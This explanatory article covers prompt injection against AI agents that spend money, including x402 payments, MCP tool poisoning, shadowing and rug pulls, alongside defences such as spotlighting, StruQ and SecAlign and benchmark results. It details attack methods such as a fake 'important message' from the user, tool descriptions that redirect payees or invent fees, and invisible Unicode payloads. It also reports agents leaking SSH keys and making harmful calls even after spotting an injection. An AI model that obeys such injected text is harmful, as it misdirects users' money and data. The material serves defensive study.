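# Prompt injection through payment requests, merchant text and tool descriptions: how AI agents are steered into spending

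## How a software agent reads, decides and pays

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. Someone places text where the model will read it, and the text changes what the software does. If the software can spend money, the attack can change whom it pays, how much, and for what. Several wallet and payment companies now offer tools that let an AI agent buy data, services or goods for a user. To use these tools, the agent has to read price quotes, product listings and web pages, and the people who write them often stand to gain from the purchase.

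A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output can cause actions such as a payment. A tool is a function that a developer has written and described to the model, such as one that searches the web or sends money. A tool call is structured output in which the model names a tool and fills in its arguments.

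Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a loop. The developer's program sends the model the user's message and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of another call. The model never runs the tools itself or sees their code, only their descriptions and whatever they return.

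### One stream of text

The model's context is all the text it reads before it produces its next output, whoever wrote that text. After a few turns of the loop, the context holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier tool calls. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

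Developers use special tags to mark one stretch of text as the user's message and another as a tool's output, and model makers train their models to give some labels more authority than others. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label. Gupta and Tembey (2026) explain in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that the same layers of the network process everything, and no hard boundary in the architecture separates instructions from data.

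The style of a piece of text can outweigh its tag once both are inside the model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal activations, using the same passages of web text under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of a tag. When the researchers put text written the way users write inside the tag for tool output, the classifier for one model still gave "user" a probability of about 88 per cent and "tool" about 9 per cent. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2 per cent of the time where this role confusion was lowest and 70 per cent of the time where it was highest.

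Telephone networks once had a similar weakness. Control tones travelled on the same line as the caller's voice, so a whistle could operate the switch. Moving the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s fixed this, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Databases have a comparable fix in parameterised queries, which prevent a user's input from running as a command. Language models have no equivalent so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C doubts that they will get one, because a model only predicts the next token and has no inherent notion of "data" or "instruction". David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders can trick into using its privileges for them.

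In indirect prompt injection, a third party tries to change what an agent does by placing text in content the agent reads, rather than by prompting it directly. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in their CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it.

Injected text does not always steer the agent, so researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of test runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The rate applies only to the attacks, model and task tested. Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 injected prompts against each of two open models and counted a success only where the response materially carried out the injected request. A reply that quoted the request or refused it did not count. On the Qwen model 800 attacks succeeded (40 per cent), and on the Gemma model 569 did (28 per cent). These figures do not give a fair ranking of the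 models, because the researchers had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that worked, 53 of them for Qwen and 234 for Gemma.

### Buying a weather report

Suppose a user asks an agent for tomorrow's forecast for New York and allows it to spend up to five cents. Base, a blockchain network, offers developers a very similar request as a first exercise, in which the agent finds a weather service, pays it and returns the forecast. The agent pays in USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar, using an open standard called x402. Under x402, the server responds with "402 Payment Required" and its terms, and the client signs a payment and retries the request.

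The purchase proceeds as follows.

1. The agent's program sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool descriptions. The model emits a call to a search tool.
2. The search tool returns a list of weather services, each with a web address, a price and some descriptive text.
3. The model picks one service and emits a call to the payment tool. In the version that Base's *Make x402 Payments* documents, the call contains the web address and a maximum payment, here five cents.
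4. Ordinary code takes over. It contacts the address and receives the server's quote: one cent, payable to a certain wallet.
5. The code checks the price against the maximum, obtains a signature and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
6. The server checks the payment, collects the money and returns the forecast, which enters the context as a tool result. The model then writes its answer to the user.

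Several parties have written into the model's context by the end.

| Text | Who writes it | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The agent's developer | General behaviour, including any rules on spending |
| The request | The user | The item and the highest acceptable price |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool server | Which tool the model calls and how it fills in the arguments |
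| Search results and web pages | Sellers, and anyone else who can post there | Which service the model picks |
| The quote, if the program shows it to the model | The seller's server | Whether the purchase goes ahead |
| The forecast | The seller's server | Whatever the agent does next |

Only the developer and the user are certain to be on the user's side. Tool descriptions need particular care because the model sees them and the user normally does not (Willison, 2025, *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*). The forecast is also a risk, even though the agent has paid for it. Base advises treating a paid response as external data and ignoring any instruction in it to send funds or reveal secrets. This is sensible, but a model can't be relied on to follow it, because models cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

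The user names the item, and the model turns it into a web address. The payee and the amount come from the seller's quote. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security analysis of x402, describes how the server returns the payee and the amount, and the client resubmits its request with a signature. In sample code from Avalanche, a blockchain network, the client takes the first offer in the server's reply and copies its payee and amount into the message it is about to sign.

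In an ordinary purchase through a software agent, the user specifies an item and a maximum price but doesn't name a payee. The seller supplies the remaining details in a quote, including the wallet address. If the quote contained a different address, nothing in the user's request would contradict it.

### The model chooses and the payment client signs

The payment client, the program that reads the quote and signs the payment, contains no language model and could run on a timer without any AI. In x402's *Quickstart for Buyers*, a developer loads the wallet's secret key into a program and wraps its usual function for web requests in a second function that handles payment. Whenever a request gets a 402 reply, the wrapper reads the terms, signs the payment and retries the request.

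Keeping signing separate from the agent protects the private key. MetaMask's *Pay for paywalled APIs (x402)* describes a script that hands signing to the wallet, so the agent never handles the key. An injected order to reveal the key would fail because the key isn't in the agent's context. The money is less well protected, because the payment client receives the web address from the model's tool call and has no independent record of what the user wanted to buy. If the model picks the wrong seller, the client will pay that seller without reporting an error.

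Products differ in the checks they place between the agent's choice and the signing of the payment. With Base, the user opens a link, reviews the payment and signs it. With MetaMask, the agent shows the user the amount and the recipient, then runs a payment command that requires a confirmation flag. The agent supplies that flag itself and is instructed to wait for the user's approval first, so this check relies partly on the model following that instruction. Coinbase's *Make an x402 Request* describes a wallet that pays within spending limits the user has configured, and warns that payments are irreversible. The standard itself, *x402 Specification v2*, leaves client budgets outside its scope.

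### Three ways a payment goes wrong

**The seller misstates its terms.** It lists an hourly forecast for one cent but then quotes four, or it takes the one cent and returns last week's weather. The payment client signs the four-cent payment because it is under the user's ceiling. A program that calls a fixed address without using a model could lose money the same way.

**A third party alters the terms on the way.** A quote may pass through a proxy, or through a tool server that fetches pages for the agent. The basic quote format in *x402 Specification v2* lists no seller signature, so a client cannot tell from the quote alone that the payee has been changed. Encrypting the web connection keeps outsiders from editing the quote, but it does not stop an intermediary that the agent connects to on purpose. The seller's server would reject the payment because the recipient does not match its terms.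 By then, however, the intermediary may hold a signed authorisation payable to a wallet of its choosing, which it can submit to the blockchain itself. This can happen even when the model chooses the correct service and makes no other mistake.

**Injected text makes the model fill in a different payee, sum or item.** The attacker has to change different things depending on the tool. With a plain transfer tool, the model writes the recipient's address itself, and an injection can substitute another. With an x402 tool like Base's, the model supplies a web address and a maximum, so the injection must get it to choose another service, raise the maximum, or buy a ten-year archive when the request was for tomorrow's forecast. The payment client then receives a genuine quote from a genuine server.

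*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which AI assistants order from AI-run restaurants and contractors. An assistant pays by giving the identifier of the proposal it accepts. The experimenters wrote manipulative text into some of the businesses' descriptions. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injections often redirected all payments to the manipulative business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed virtually no susceptibility to any of the tactics. The results cover only models available in 2025, and the attacks came from a short prepared list, so they don't show that Sonnet 4.5 would resist an attacker who keeps revising the text.

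Of these failures, only injection always requires the model to be misled, so the right defence depends on the failure. Better training does not stop an intermediary from altering a quote after the model has made its choice, and a seller's signature on the quote does not help if the model has already picked the wrong shop. A dishonest seller can also cause two failures with one false sentence in a listing, by misdescribing the goods and steering the buyer's model.

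### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a value that the payment client computes from a message and a secret key. Others can check it without knowing the key, and the check fails if anyone changes the message. In the common form of x402 payment, the signed message contains the payer, the payee, the amount, a period of validity and a number that works only once, so the signature protects these details from changes after signing. Servers usually leave checking and collecting payments to a service called a facilitator. Cloudflare explains that the facilitator holds no funds and only verifies and broadcasts what the client has already signed. A dishonest facilitator therefore could not redirect the payment to itself or increase the amount.

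The signed message contains nothing about the weather, the user's request, the pages the model read or the services it passed over. Avalanche says the signature "proves user consent", which is fair if the user looked at the terms before signing. When a program signs automatically, the signature proves only that software with access to the key accepted those terms. The facilitator checks that the signature is valid, that the payer has enough money, and that the amount and recipient match the quote, but it has no copy of the user's request to compare with the payment.

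More elaborate signing does not remove the problem by itself. AP2, Google's protocol for purchases by agents, uses signed records called mandates to document what a user or agent authorised. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which reports attacks on AP2, distinguishes the integrity of the execution from the integrity of the decision. Injected text influences the decision before anyone signs, so the protocol can carry out a purchase exactly as signed even when the user wanted something else. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) makes the same point about the shopping cart. A signed cart does not record whether the user asked for the product in it or a merchant's text led the agent to choose it.

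## 2022 to 2024: models with tools are told to ignore instructions in data

Since 2022, developers have tried to protect an agent's decision before it signs a payment. At first they relied mainly on instruction-level defences, which tell or train a model which text to obey and which to treat as data.

Prompt injection predates agents that can spend money. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence into French, would follow an instruction in the sentence and print a joke phrase instead. He also tried warning the model that the text might contain trick directions. The day after Goodside's demonstration, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

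Goodside typed the instruction into the prompt himself. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) instead placed instructions in content that a model retrieves, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. In one demonstration, on a search application built with GPT-4, they hid one injection in the middle of a full Wikipedia article and set up a second to be retrieved by an unusual search query, so that the first could lead the model to the second.

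The change matters for payments because the same words can be harmless or hostile. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account, which is harmless when the user makes it but an attack when it appears in a retrieved document. A filter for dangerous language would miss the attack, so the model has to keep track of who wrote the words.

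### The first tests with money

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in four simulated environments: an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. The banking agent has 11 tools for jobs such as making transactions and summarising statements. The bank has 16 user tasks, including paying a bill stored as a text file and adding up a month's spending, and 9 injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. Pairing each user task with each injection task produces 144 of the benchmark's 629 test cases.

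One injection task asks the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Others use a payment to smuggle out information. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists one that asks for a transaction naming the user's music streaming service. The amount hardly matters to the attacker, who wants the name of the service, which the agent can find in the transaction history.

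Debenedetti and colleagues placed the injected text inside realistic content that the agent had to read to do the user's task. In their standard attack, they wrote the text as an important message from the user, addressed the model by name and asked it to do the attacker's task first. A program scored each run by checking the state of the simulated bank against the attacker's goal. They avoided using a language model as the judge because the injected text might hijack it too.

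GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task in 47.7 per cent of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 33.9 per cent and Claude 3 Opus in 11.3 per cent. Command R+, an open model, did so in only 1 per cent, but it also completed just a quarter of the user tasks without an attack. Weak models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions, so a low rate can reflect a lack of ability. The software around the model also affects the result. Inspect Evals measured 31.4 per cent for the same version of GPT-4o under the same type of attack.

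Attacks succeeded more often in AgentDojo's banking environment than in its environments on average. *The Task Shield* (2024), which tests a defence on AgentDojo, reports an attack success rate of 62.5 per cent for GPT-4o on the banking cases, or 90 out of 144. The agent also completed the user's own task in 69.4 per cent of the attacked runs. Because the two rates add up to 131.9 per cent, the agent must have completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 31.9 per cent of runs, where a user who checked only their own task would have missed the attack.

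The money in AgentDojo was imaginary, but in November 2024 an agent called Freysa lost real money in a contest set up for that purpose. Players paid to send messages to Freysa, which had a tool that could transfer the prize pool to the sender and end the game. Its prompt and source code were public. Willison (2024) reports that 195 people sent 482 messages, that the price of a message reached $444.36, and that the prize was worth around $45,000. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) gives a slightly higher figure for the prize.

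According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, the winning player got the agent to treat approveTransfer, its function for releasing the prize money, as also authorising incoming funds. The player then offered a $100 donation that supposedly needed approval, and the agent called the function. A rule against giving money away is little help when the model treats the transfer as incoming money.

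A user persuaded Freysa directly, in their own message, rather than through tool-mediated content, which is text that reaches an agent through a tool. A defence that teaches a model to distrust web pages and files would not have applied. The contest still shows that a low success rate can be dangerous, because one message in 482, about 0.2 per cent, was enough to empty the pool.

### Warnings and delimiters

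Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's December invoice. The invoice gives the total and the supplier's account number, but someone has added a line asking for payment to a new account. The agent can't ignore the invoice, because it has no other source for the account number. A defence must let the model use the invoice without obeying the added line.

The easiest defence is to add a warning to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, to ignore any instructions in the file. But only training can make the model obey the warning rather than the line added to the file. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft found that a warning made almost no difference with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It helped more with an older model, text-davinci-003, but many attacks still succeeded.

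A related technique repeats the user's request after every tool result, so that "pay the December bill" is the last thing the model reads before it acts. Debenedetti and colleagues thought this was a reasonable defense against their own attack but doubted that it would keep working, because an injection could also tell the model to ignore future instructions.

Delimiters mark where the untrusted text begins and ends. The program puts one symbol before the invoice and another after it, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this cut the attack success rate by about half, from roughly 60 per cent. Hines and colleagues still advised against relying on it. An attacker who learns the closing symbol can type it into the invoice just above the added line, so that the request for a new account appears to be outside the untrusted block.

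### Spotlighting

Spotlighting is Hines and colleagues' name for a family of techniques that make the origin of a text more obvious to the model. The simplest technique puts delimiters around the text. Datamarking marks the text throughout. The program replaces every space in the invoice with a character such as a caret, and the system prompt explains that text marked this way contains no instructions to follow. The request for a new account then also has carets between its words, so forging a closing delimiter no longer makes it look separate from the invoice.

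An attacker who knows the scheme could avoid the marks by writing a line without spaces. The researchers therefore recommend inserting the marks at random positions and choosing a new mark for every call. If the mark consists of *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, an attacker guesses it with probability 1/*N*<sup>*k*</sup>. For five characters from a set of 20, that is 1 in 3.2 million.

In the third technique, encoding, the program converts the entire invoice into Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of ordinary characters. Capable models can read Base64 directly. A simple letter-substitution cipher would be less safe, because an attacker could write the instruction in scrambled letters that the defence would turn back into plain text.

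When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised documents, datamarking reduced the attack success rate from about 50 per cent to 3.1 per cent, and encoding reduced it to zero. But the test used 1,000 synthetic documents containing a simple injected instruction to drop the task and answer with a single keyword. None of the attacks asked the model to move money. GPT-3.5 Turbo also made mistakes when it decoded text, and a wrong digit does more harm in an account number than in a summary. Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the most capable models.

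They also admitted that they did not clearly understand why spotlighting works. Google's researchers later concluded, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), that their version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an attack. If that is right, the marks do less than their inventors hoped to help the model identify who wrote the invoice. In any case, the marks don't distinguish the supplier's real account number from the fraudulent one, because both carry them.

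### The instruction hierarchy

Training a model to prioritize some sources over others can be more reliable than asking it to in a prompt. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the text in its context by source, with the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs, and finally tool outputs. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones and ignore it if it conflicts with them.

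For conflicting instructions, the researchers trained the model to respond to an input containing an attack as it would have without the attack. To get examples for web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections that confused the first. They left injections through other tools out of the training so that they could test whether it also worked on those.

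For the invoice, a training example would include the added line and give payment to the supplier's original account, not the new one, as the correct response. But an invoice consists largely of legitimate instructions, such as where to pay and by when. Wallace and colleagues avoided having to separate these from injected ones in 2024 by treating every instruction found during browsing or tool use as one to ignore, and they listed a finer rule as future work. The blanket rule does little harm in a web search. Applied strictly to a bill, it would also exclude the supplier's own payment details. If it is relaxed to let the model use payment details, it doesn't establish which account is genuine.

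Training improved resistance in all the main evaluations, by up to 63 per cent, and helped against injections through tools the training had not covered. It worked far better than writing the same ranking into the system prompt. The trained model refused more often than before on two tests made of harmless requests that resemble attacks.

### Fine-tuning with StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) concentrated on the completion attack, in which the attacker writes a fake reply into the data, as if the model had finished its job, and follows it with a new request. In the invoice, the attacker would write that the bill is paid, copy the markers that open a new request, and then order the model to pay the new account. When the attacker used the genuine markers, the attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time against undefended versions of two small open models, Llama and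 Mistral.

StruQ has two parts. The first is an ordinary program that receives the instruction and the data separately. It deletes any imitation of its reserved separator tokens from the data, repeating until none remains, and then joins the instruction and the data with the real separators. This prevents the invoice from containing a real separator. The second part is fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. Half of the training examples are unchanged. In most of the others, the researchers add a stray instruction to the data, sometimes after a fake reply, and still train the model to answer the original request.

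Every hand-written attack then succeeded 2 per cent of the time or less, and the quality of ordinary answers barely changed. Automated attacks succeeded more often. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the attacker's chosen output more likely. It still succeeded against the defended Llama model in 58 per cent of cases, down from 97 per cent.

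SecAlign, from Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLMs to Be Robust Against Prompt Injection*, changes what the training rewards. Let *x* be the input with the injection, *y*<sub>w</sub> the desired response and *y*<sub>l</sub> the response the attacker wants. For the invoice, *y*<sub>w</sub> is payment to the supplier and *y*<sub>l</sub> is payment to the new account. StruQ minimises

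−log *p*(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*),

which makes the right payment more likely. In a classifier with a handful of possible answers, this would automatically make the wrong answers less likely. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, so the probability of *y*<sub>w</sub> can rise without much of a fall in *y*<sub>l</sub>. SecAlign trains on both responses together and pushes the model towards the first and away from the second.

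With this training, GCG attacks on Mistral succeeded 2 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent under StruQ, although the training had included no GCG attacks. Across three open models, hand-written attacks never succeeded and optimised ones succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes how attacks tailored to a model's architecture broke defences of this kind.

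### What the results supported at the end of 2024

At the end of 2024 there was good reason to think that training could stop most injections without making a model much less useful. SecAlign's figures were the strongest evidence, and OpenAI had already built the instruction hierarchy into a commercial model, GPT-4o mini. But Chen, Piet and colleagues called StruQ "not yet fully secure". Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks, and left open whether any model could become robust enough for high-stakes agents.

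The StruQ and SecAlign experiments measured models' written output, not their tool calls. Prompt-based defences did much worse when an agent could move money, even simulated money, than they had on documents. *The Task Shield* gives these success rates for the "important message" attack in AgentDojo's bank.

| Defence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 34.0% |
| Delimiters | 61.8% | 33.3% |
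| Repeating the user's request | 46.5% | 17.4% |
| Choosing the tools in advance | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Task Shield | 6.3% | 6.3% |

Delimiters had almost no effect. GPT-4o mini's lower rates may be partly due to its training in the instruction hierarchy, but it was also the weaker agent. When there was no attack, it completed only half of the banking tasks, compared with three quarters for GPT-4o.

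The last two defences do not rely on the acting model to ignore injected instructions. In one, the model chooses its tools before it reads any outside text. An agent adding up last month's spending would therefore have no payment tool for an attacker to use, but an agent paying a bill would still need one. The other, Task Shield, uses additional model calls to check whether each instruction and action serves the user's goal. A payment to a new account might well pass this check as part of paying the bill, and *The Task Shield* lists adaptive attacks as a weakness.

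### Fixed attacks

Most of these tests used fixed attacks, meaning that the researchers chose a few wordings for the injected text and ran them against each defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and keeps revising the attack to get past it. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses the benchmark to study automatically generated attacks.

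The wording of an attack could greatly change its success rate. Against GPT-4o with no defence, the "important message" attack succeeded in 62.5 per cent of banking cases, while an older attack that simply told the model to ignore its previous instructions succeeded in 8.3 per cent. Testing only the older wording would have made the undefended agent look much safer than it was.

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which showed how much testing with fixed attacks can understate a model's vulnerability. It tested the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released the previous October, which resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks well. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using a random sample of the office tasks, then tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack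 succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the best existing attack. The new attacks also worked on AgentDojo's banking tasks, although the team had not written them for those tasks.

CAISI then repeated five of its attacks 25 times each, because a model can respond differently to the same text on different runs. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent after one attempt to 80 per cent after 25. A fraudster who can keep sending invoices has a chance of success closer to 80 per cent.

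## April 2025 onward: hidden orders in tool descriptions

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs published attacks that hid instructions in tool descriptions, which an agent reads before it fetches anything. Most earlier tests had put the attacker's text in something the agent fetched while it worked, such as a document or an invoice.

### How a description reaches the model

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A developer publishes an MCP server, which offers one or more tools. The user's application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, contains an MCP client that connects to the server.

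The client first asks the server for its tools with a tools/list request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, gives a sample reply for a weather tool. The reply contains a name, a one-line description and an input schema, which lists and explains the tool's arguments. The application copies this text into the model's context.

Whoever runs a server writes the names, descriptions and input schemas of its tools. Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in those fields instead of in a tool's results. The attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to open a particular page, because the text is in the context from the start. The context also contains the descriptions from every other connected server, so text from one server can change how the model uses a tool from another.

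The specification requires clients to distrust a tool's "annotations", optional fields about its behaviour, unless they come from a trusted server. It has no such rule for descriptions. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) audited the code of 12 agent-building frameworks and found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of them. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all five.

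### Three attacks from Invariant Labs

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April, begins with a tool that adds two numbers. The researchers gave it an extra argument for a free-text note. In the description, they wrote that the tool would fail unless the model first read a private settings file and copied it into the note. They also asked the model to distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. Cursor's agent complied, and also sent the user's SSH key (a secret file that gives access to other computers). Cursor did ask the user to approve the call, but its dialog hid part of the input, including the key.

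The second attack used two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with another calculator. The calculator's description contained a false technical rule that all email had to go through a certain address. When the user asked the agent to email a specific person, it sent the message to the attacker instead. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The attacker's tool doesn't need to run, so the user may see only a call to the trusted email tool.

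In the third attack, known as a rug pull, the server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. Willison describes a demonstration in which a harmless "fact of the day" tool later swapped its description for a malicious one. The new description changed the recipient of messages sent through a separate WhatsApp server and added the user's message history to them. It also put a long run of spaces before the stolen history, which pushed the history off the edge of Cursor's approval window. The window still showed the attacker's phone number, but the user would have had to notice it was wrong.

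### Measuring tool poisoning with MCPTox

Invariant Labs had demonstrated a few cases. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. The researchers wrote its 1,348 test cases with the help of language models and checked them by hand. Each case pairs an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool added to the real server's list. An attack succeeds if the model calls a legitimate tool to carry out the attacker's action. The benchmark scores the model's call without confirming that it would have caused harm.

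The researchers tested 20 agent settings, counting some models twice because they were run with reasoning both on and off. The average attack success rate was 36.5 per cent, and the highest was 72.8 per cent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in less than 3 per cent of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned text and carried on with the user's request.

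More capable models were often more vulnerable. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-32b raised the attack success rate from 23.7 to 58.5 per cent. Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest that models better at following instructions are also better at following the attacker's.

Attacks written for tool results hardly worked when placed in tool descriptions. On one model, attacks from an older benchmark succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 41.8 per cent for those written for MCPTox. The model reads a tool result as the latest text in its context, while a description is one of many that arrived earlier. The researchers concluded that a poisoned description also needs to specify when the model should act and give a plausible reason.

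### How the attacks could carry over to payments

Invariant Labs' attacks stole files and redirected messages. Similar attacks could make an agent misspend money, although researchers have demonstrated only parts of them.

| Attack on spending | Demonstrated | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Changed payee | A description changes the recipient in a trusted email or messaging tool | The same change works in a payment tool |
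| Invented fee | A description makes the agent call an unrelated tool before it does the task | The unrelated tool can be a payment tool |
| Paid tool chosen over a free one | A description makes the model pick the attacker's tool over equivalent ones | The user pays for a service that was available free |
| Repeated paid calls | A malicious server makes the agent's chain of tool calls longer | Each extra call carries a charge |

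Suppose an agent is connected to a trusted wallet server and to a free currency converter from an unknown developer. A line in the converter's description could claim that all transfers must go through a certain address. The MCPTox benchmark includes a similar attack, in which the agent uses the right tool but the poisoned text changes one of its arguments. This type of attack was the most successful in the benchmark, at 46.7 per cent on average. An x402 tool like Base's has no payee argument to change.

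The converter's description could also claim that the agent must pay a small licence fee before each conversion. In MCPTox, false rules that required the agent to use another tool before an ordinary task succeeded 26.7 per cent of the time. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of attack. One model rewrites the description, a second tries to detect the attack, and a third tests whether an agent obeys it. The success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 48.2 per cent with handwritten descriptions to 84.2 per cent with automated ones. An invented fee might seem especially plausible to an agent that uses x402, where services routinely require payment before delivery.

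### Getting the model to choose a paid tool

A seller can also profit without redirecting any payment, by getting the model to choose its tool. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MPMA*, placed one manipulated server among five rivals with the same function, so random selection would pick it one time in six. When they added a sentence calling it the best tool in the world, models chose it every time in almost all settings. Subtler advertising, such as a claim that experts favour the tool, worked less consistently. Across four styles of advertising, the average selection rate ranged from 22 per cent for GPT-4o to 92 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sellers can use similar wording in the directories that list x402 services.

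Wang, Li and colleagues estimated that a manipulated server could take about $248,000 a year in web-search fees from its rivals, but an arithmetic error makes this figure too high. They assumed that the most popular search server gets 17,000 paid calls a day at half a cent each, which comes to about $31,000 a year, not the $310,250 they reported. The advantage could also shrink if every seller used the same trick. In a test where six of eight servers had manipulated names or descriptions, three of the five models chose an unmanipulated one.

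Agents with many tools often choose one in two steps. A search program called a retriever finds the tool descriptions most similar to the request, and the model then picks a tool from those results. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) developed ToolHijacker, which writes one part of a tool's description to influence the retriever and another to influence the model. They prepared the attack on substitute models and tools, without access to the target system, yet it succeeded 96.43 per cent of the time against GPT-4o on one benchmark.

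Once the agent has chosen a paid tool, the seller earns more if the agent calls it repeatedly. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) lists this as a threat, and experiments have come close to it. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious server that lengthens the agent's work after a legitimate first call, and measures how many tokens this uses. *OverServe* (2026) combines an added tool with a specially written prompt to increase the number of calls. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent also passes the checks on its original task, so the user might notice only the bill. A maximum price per call would not help much, because forty forecasts at one cent each cost 40 cents even though every payment is below a five-cent ceiling. Some payment tools have shipped with no spending limit.

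### Newer models

Studies published in 2026 differ widely on how vulnerable models are, partly because they tested different models. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) found that the five most capable models it tested obeyed poisoned descriptions in over 89 per cent of cases, but it covered models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, which were no longer new.

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models, including several much newer ones, on 45 attack scenarios. They let the agents' tools run and set up a server to receive any stolen data. The attacks succeeded 22.9 per cent of the time overall, ranging from 0.4 per cent against Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 per cent against Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 was vulnerable in 8 of 530 tests and explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. It refused far more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in MCPTox, where the refusal rate was less than 3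 per cent, though the two tests used different attacks.

A newer model from the same company is not always safer. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. The framework made little difference, as nine of the 12 had success rates between 23 and 26 per cent.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks on a related standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. It compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the five attacks that relied on how a description presented the tool, three worked less well on the newer models and two worked equally well on both groups. Two other attacks, which needed only the malicious tool to be present, still succeeded 94 and 100 per cent of the time.

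The best models therefore resist known attacks much better than their predecessors. But Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios largely on published techniques, and an attacker can search for new wording. In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to revise tool descriptions repeatedly based on an agent's responses. On one benchmark, the agent called the chosen tool with the attacker's argument 95.32 per cent of the time. Dai and colleagues mention the recipient of a payment as an argument that an attacker might want to change.

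### Showing descriptions to users

Invariant Labs recommended that applications show users the same tool descriptions that the model reads. Anyone who read the calculator's description would then have seen the instructions in it. But the displayed text may still leave out invisible characters, which reach the model but do not appear in the approval view. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines this technique.

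Visible text can also look harmless. Wang, Li and colleagues asked five language models to flag suspicious tool descriptions. They flagged 10 per cent of the originals, but at most 5 per cent of the advertising versions after an algorithm had refined them to look less suspicious. Users are also unlikely to object to a false claim that experts recommend a tool.

### Pinning and scanning

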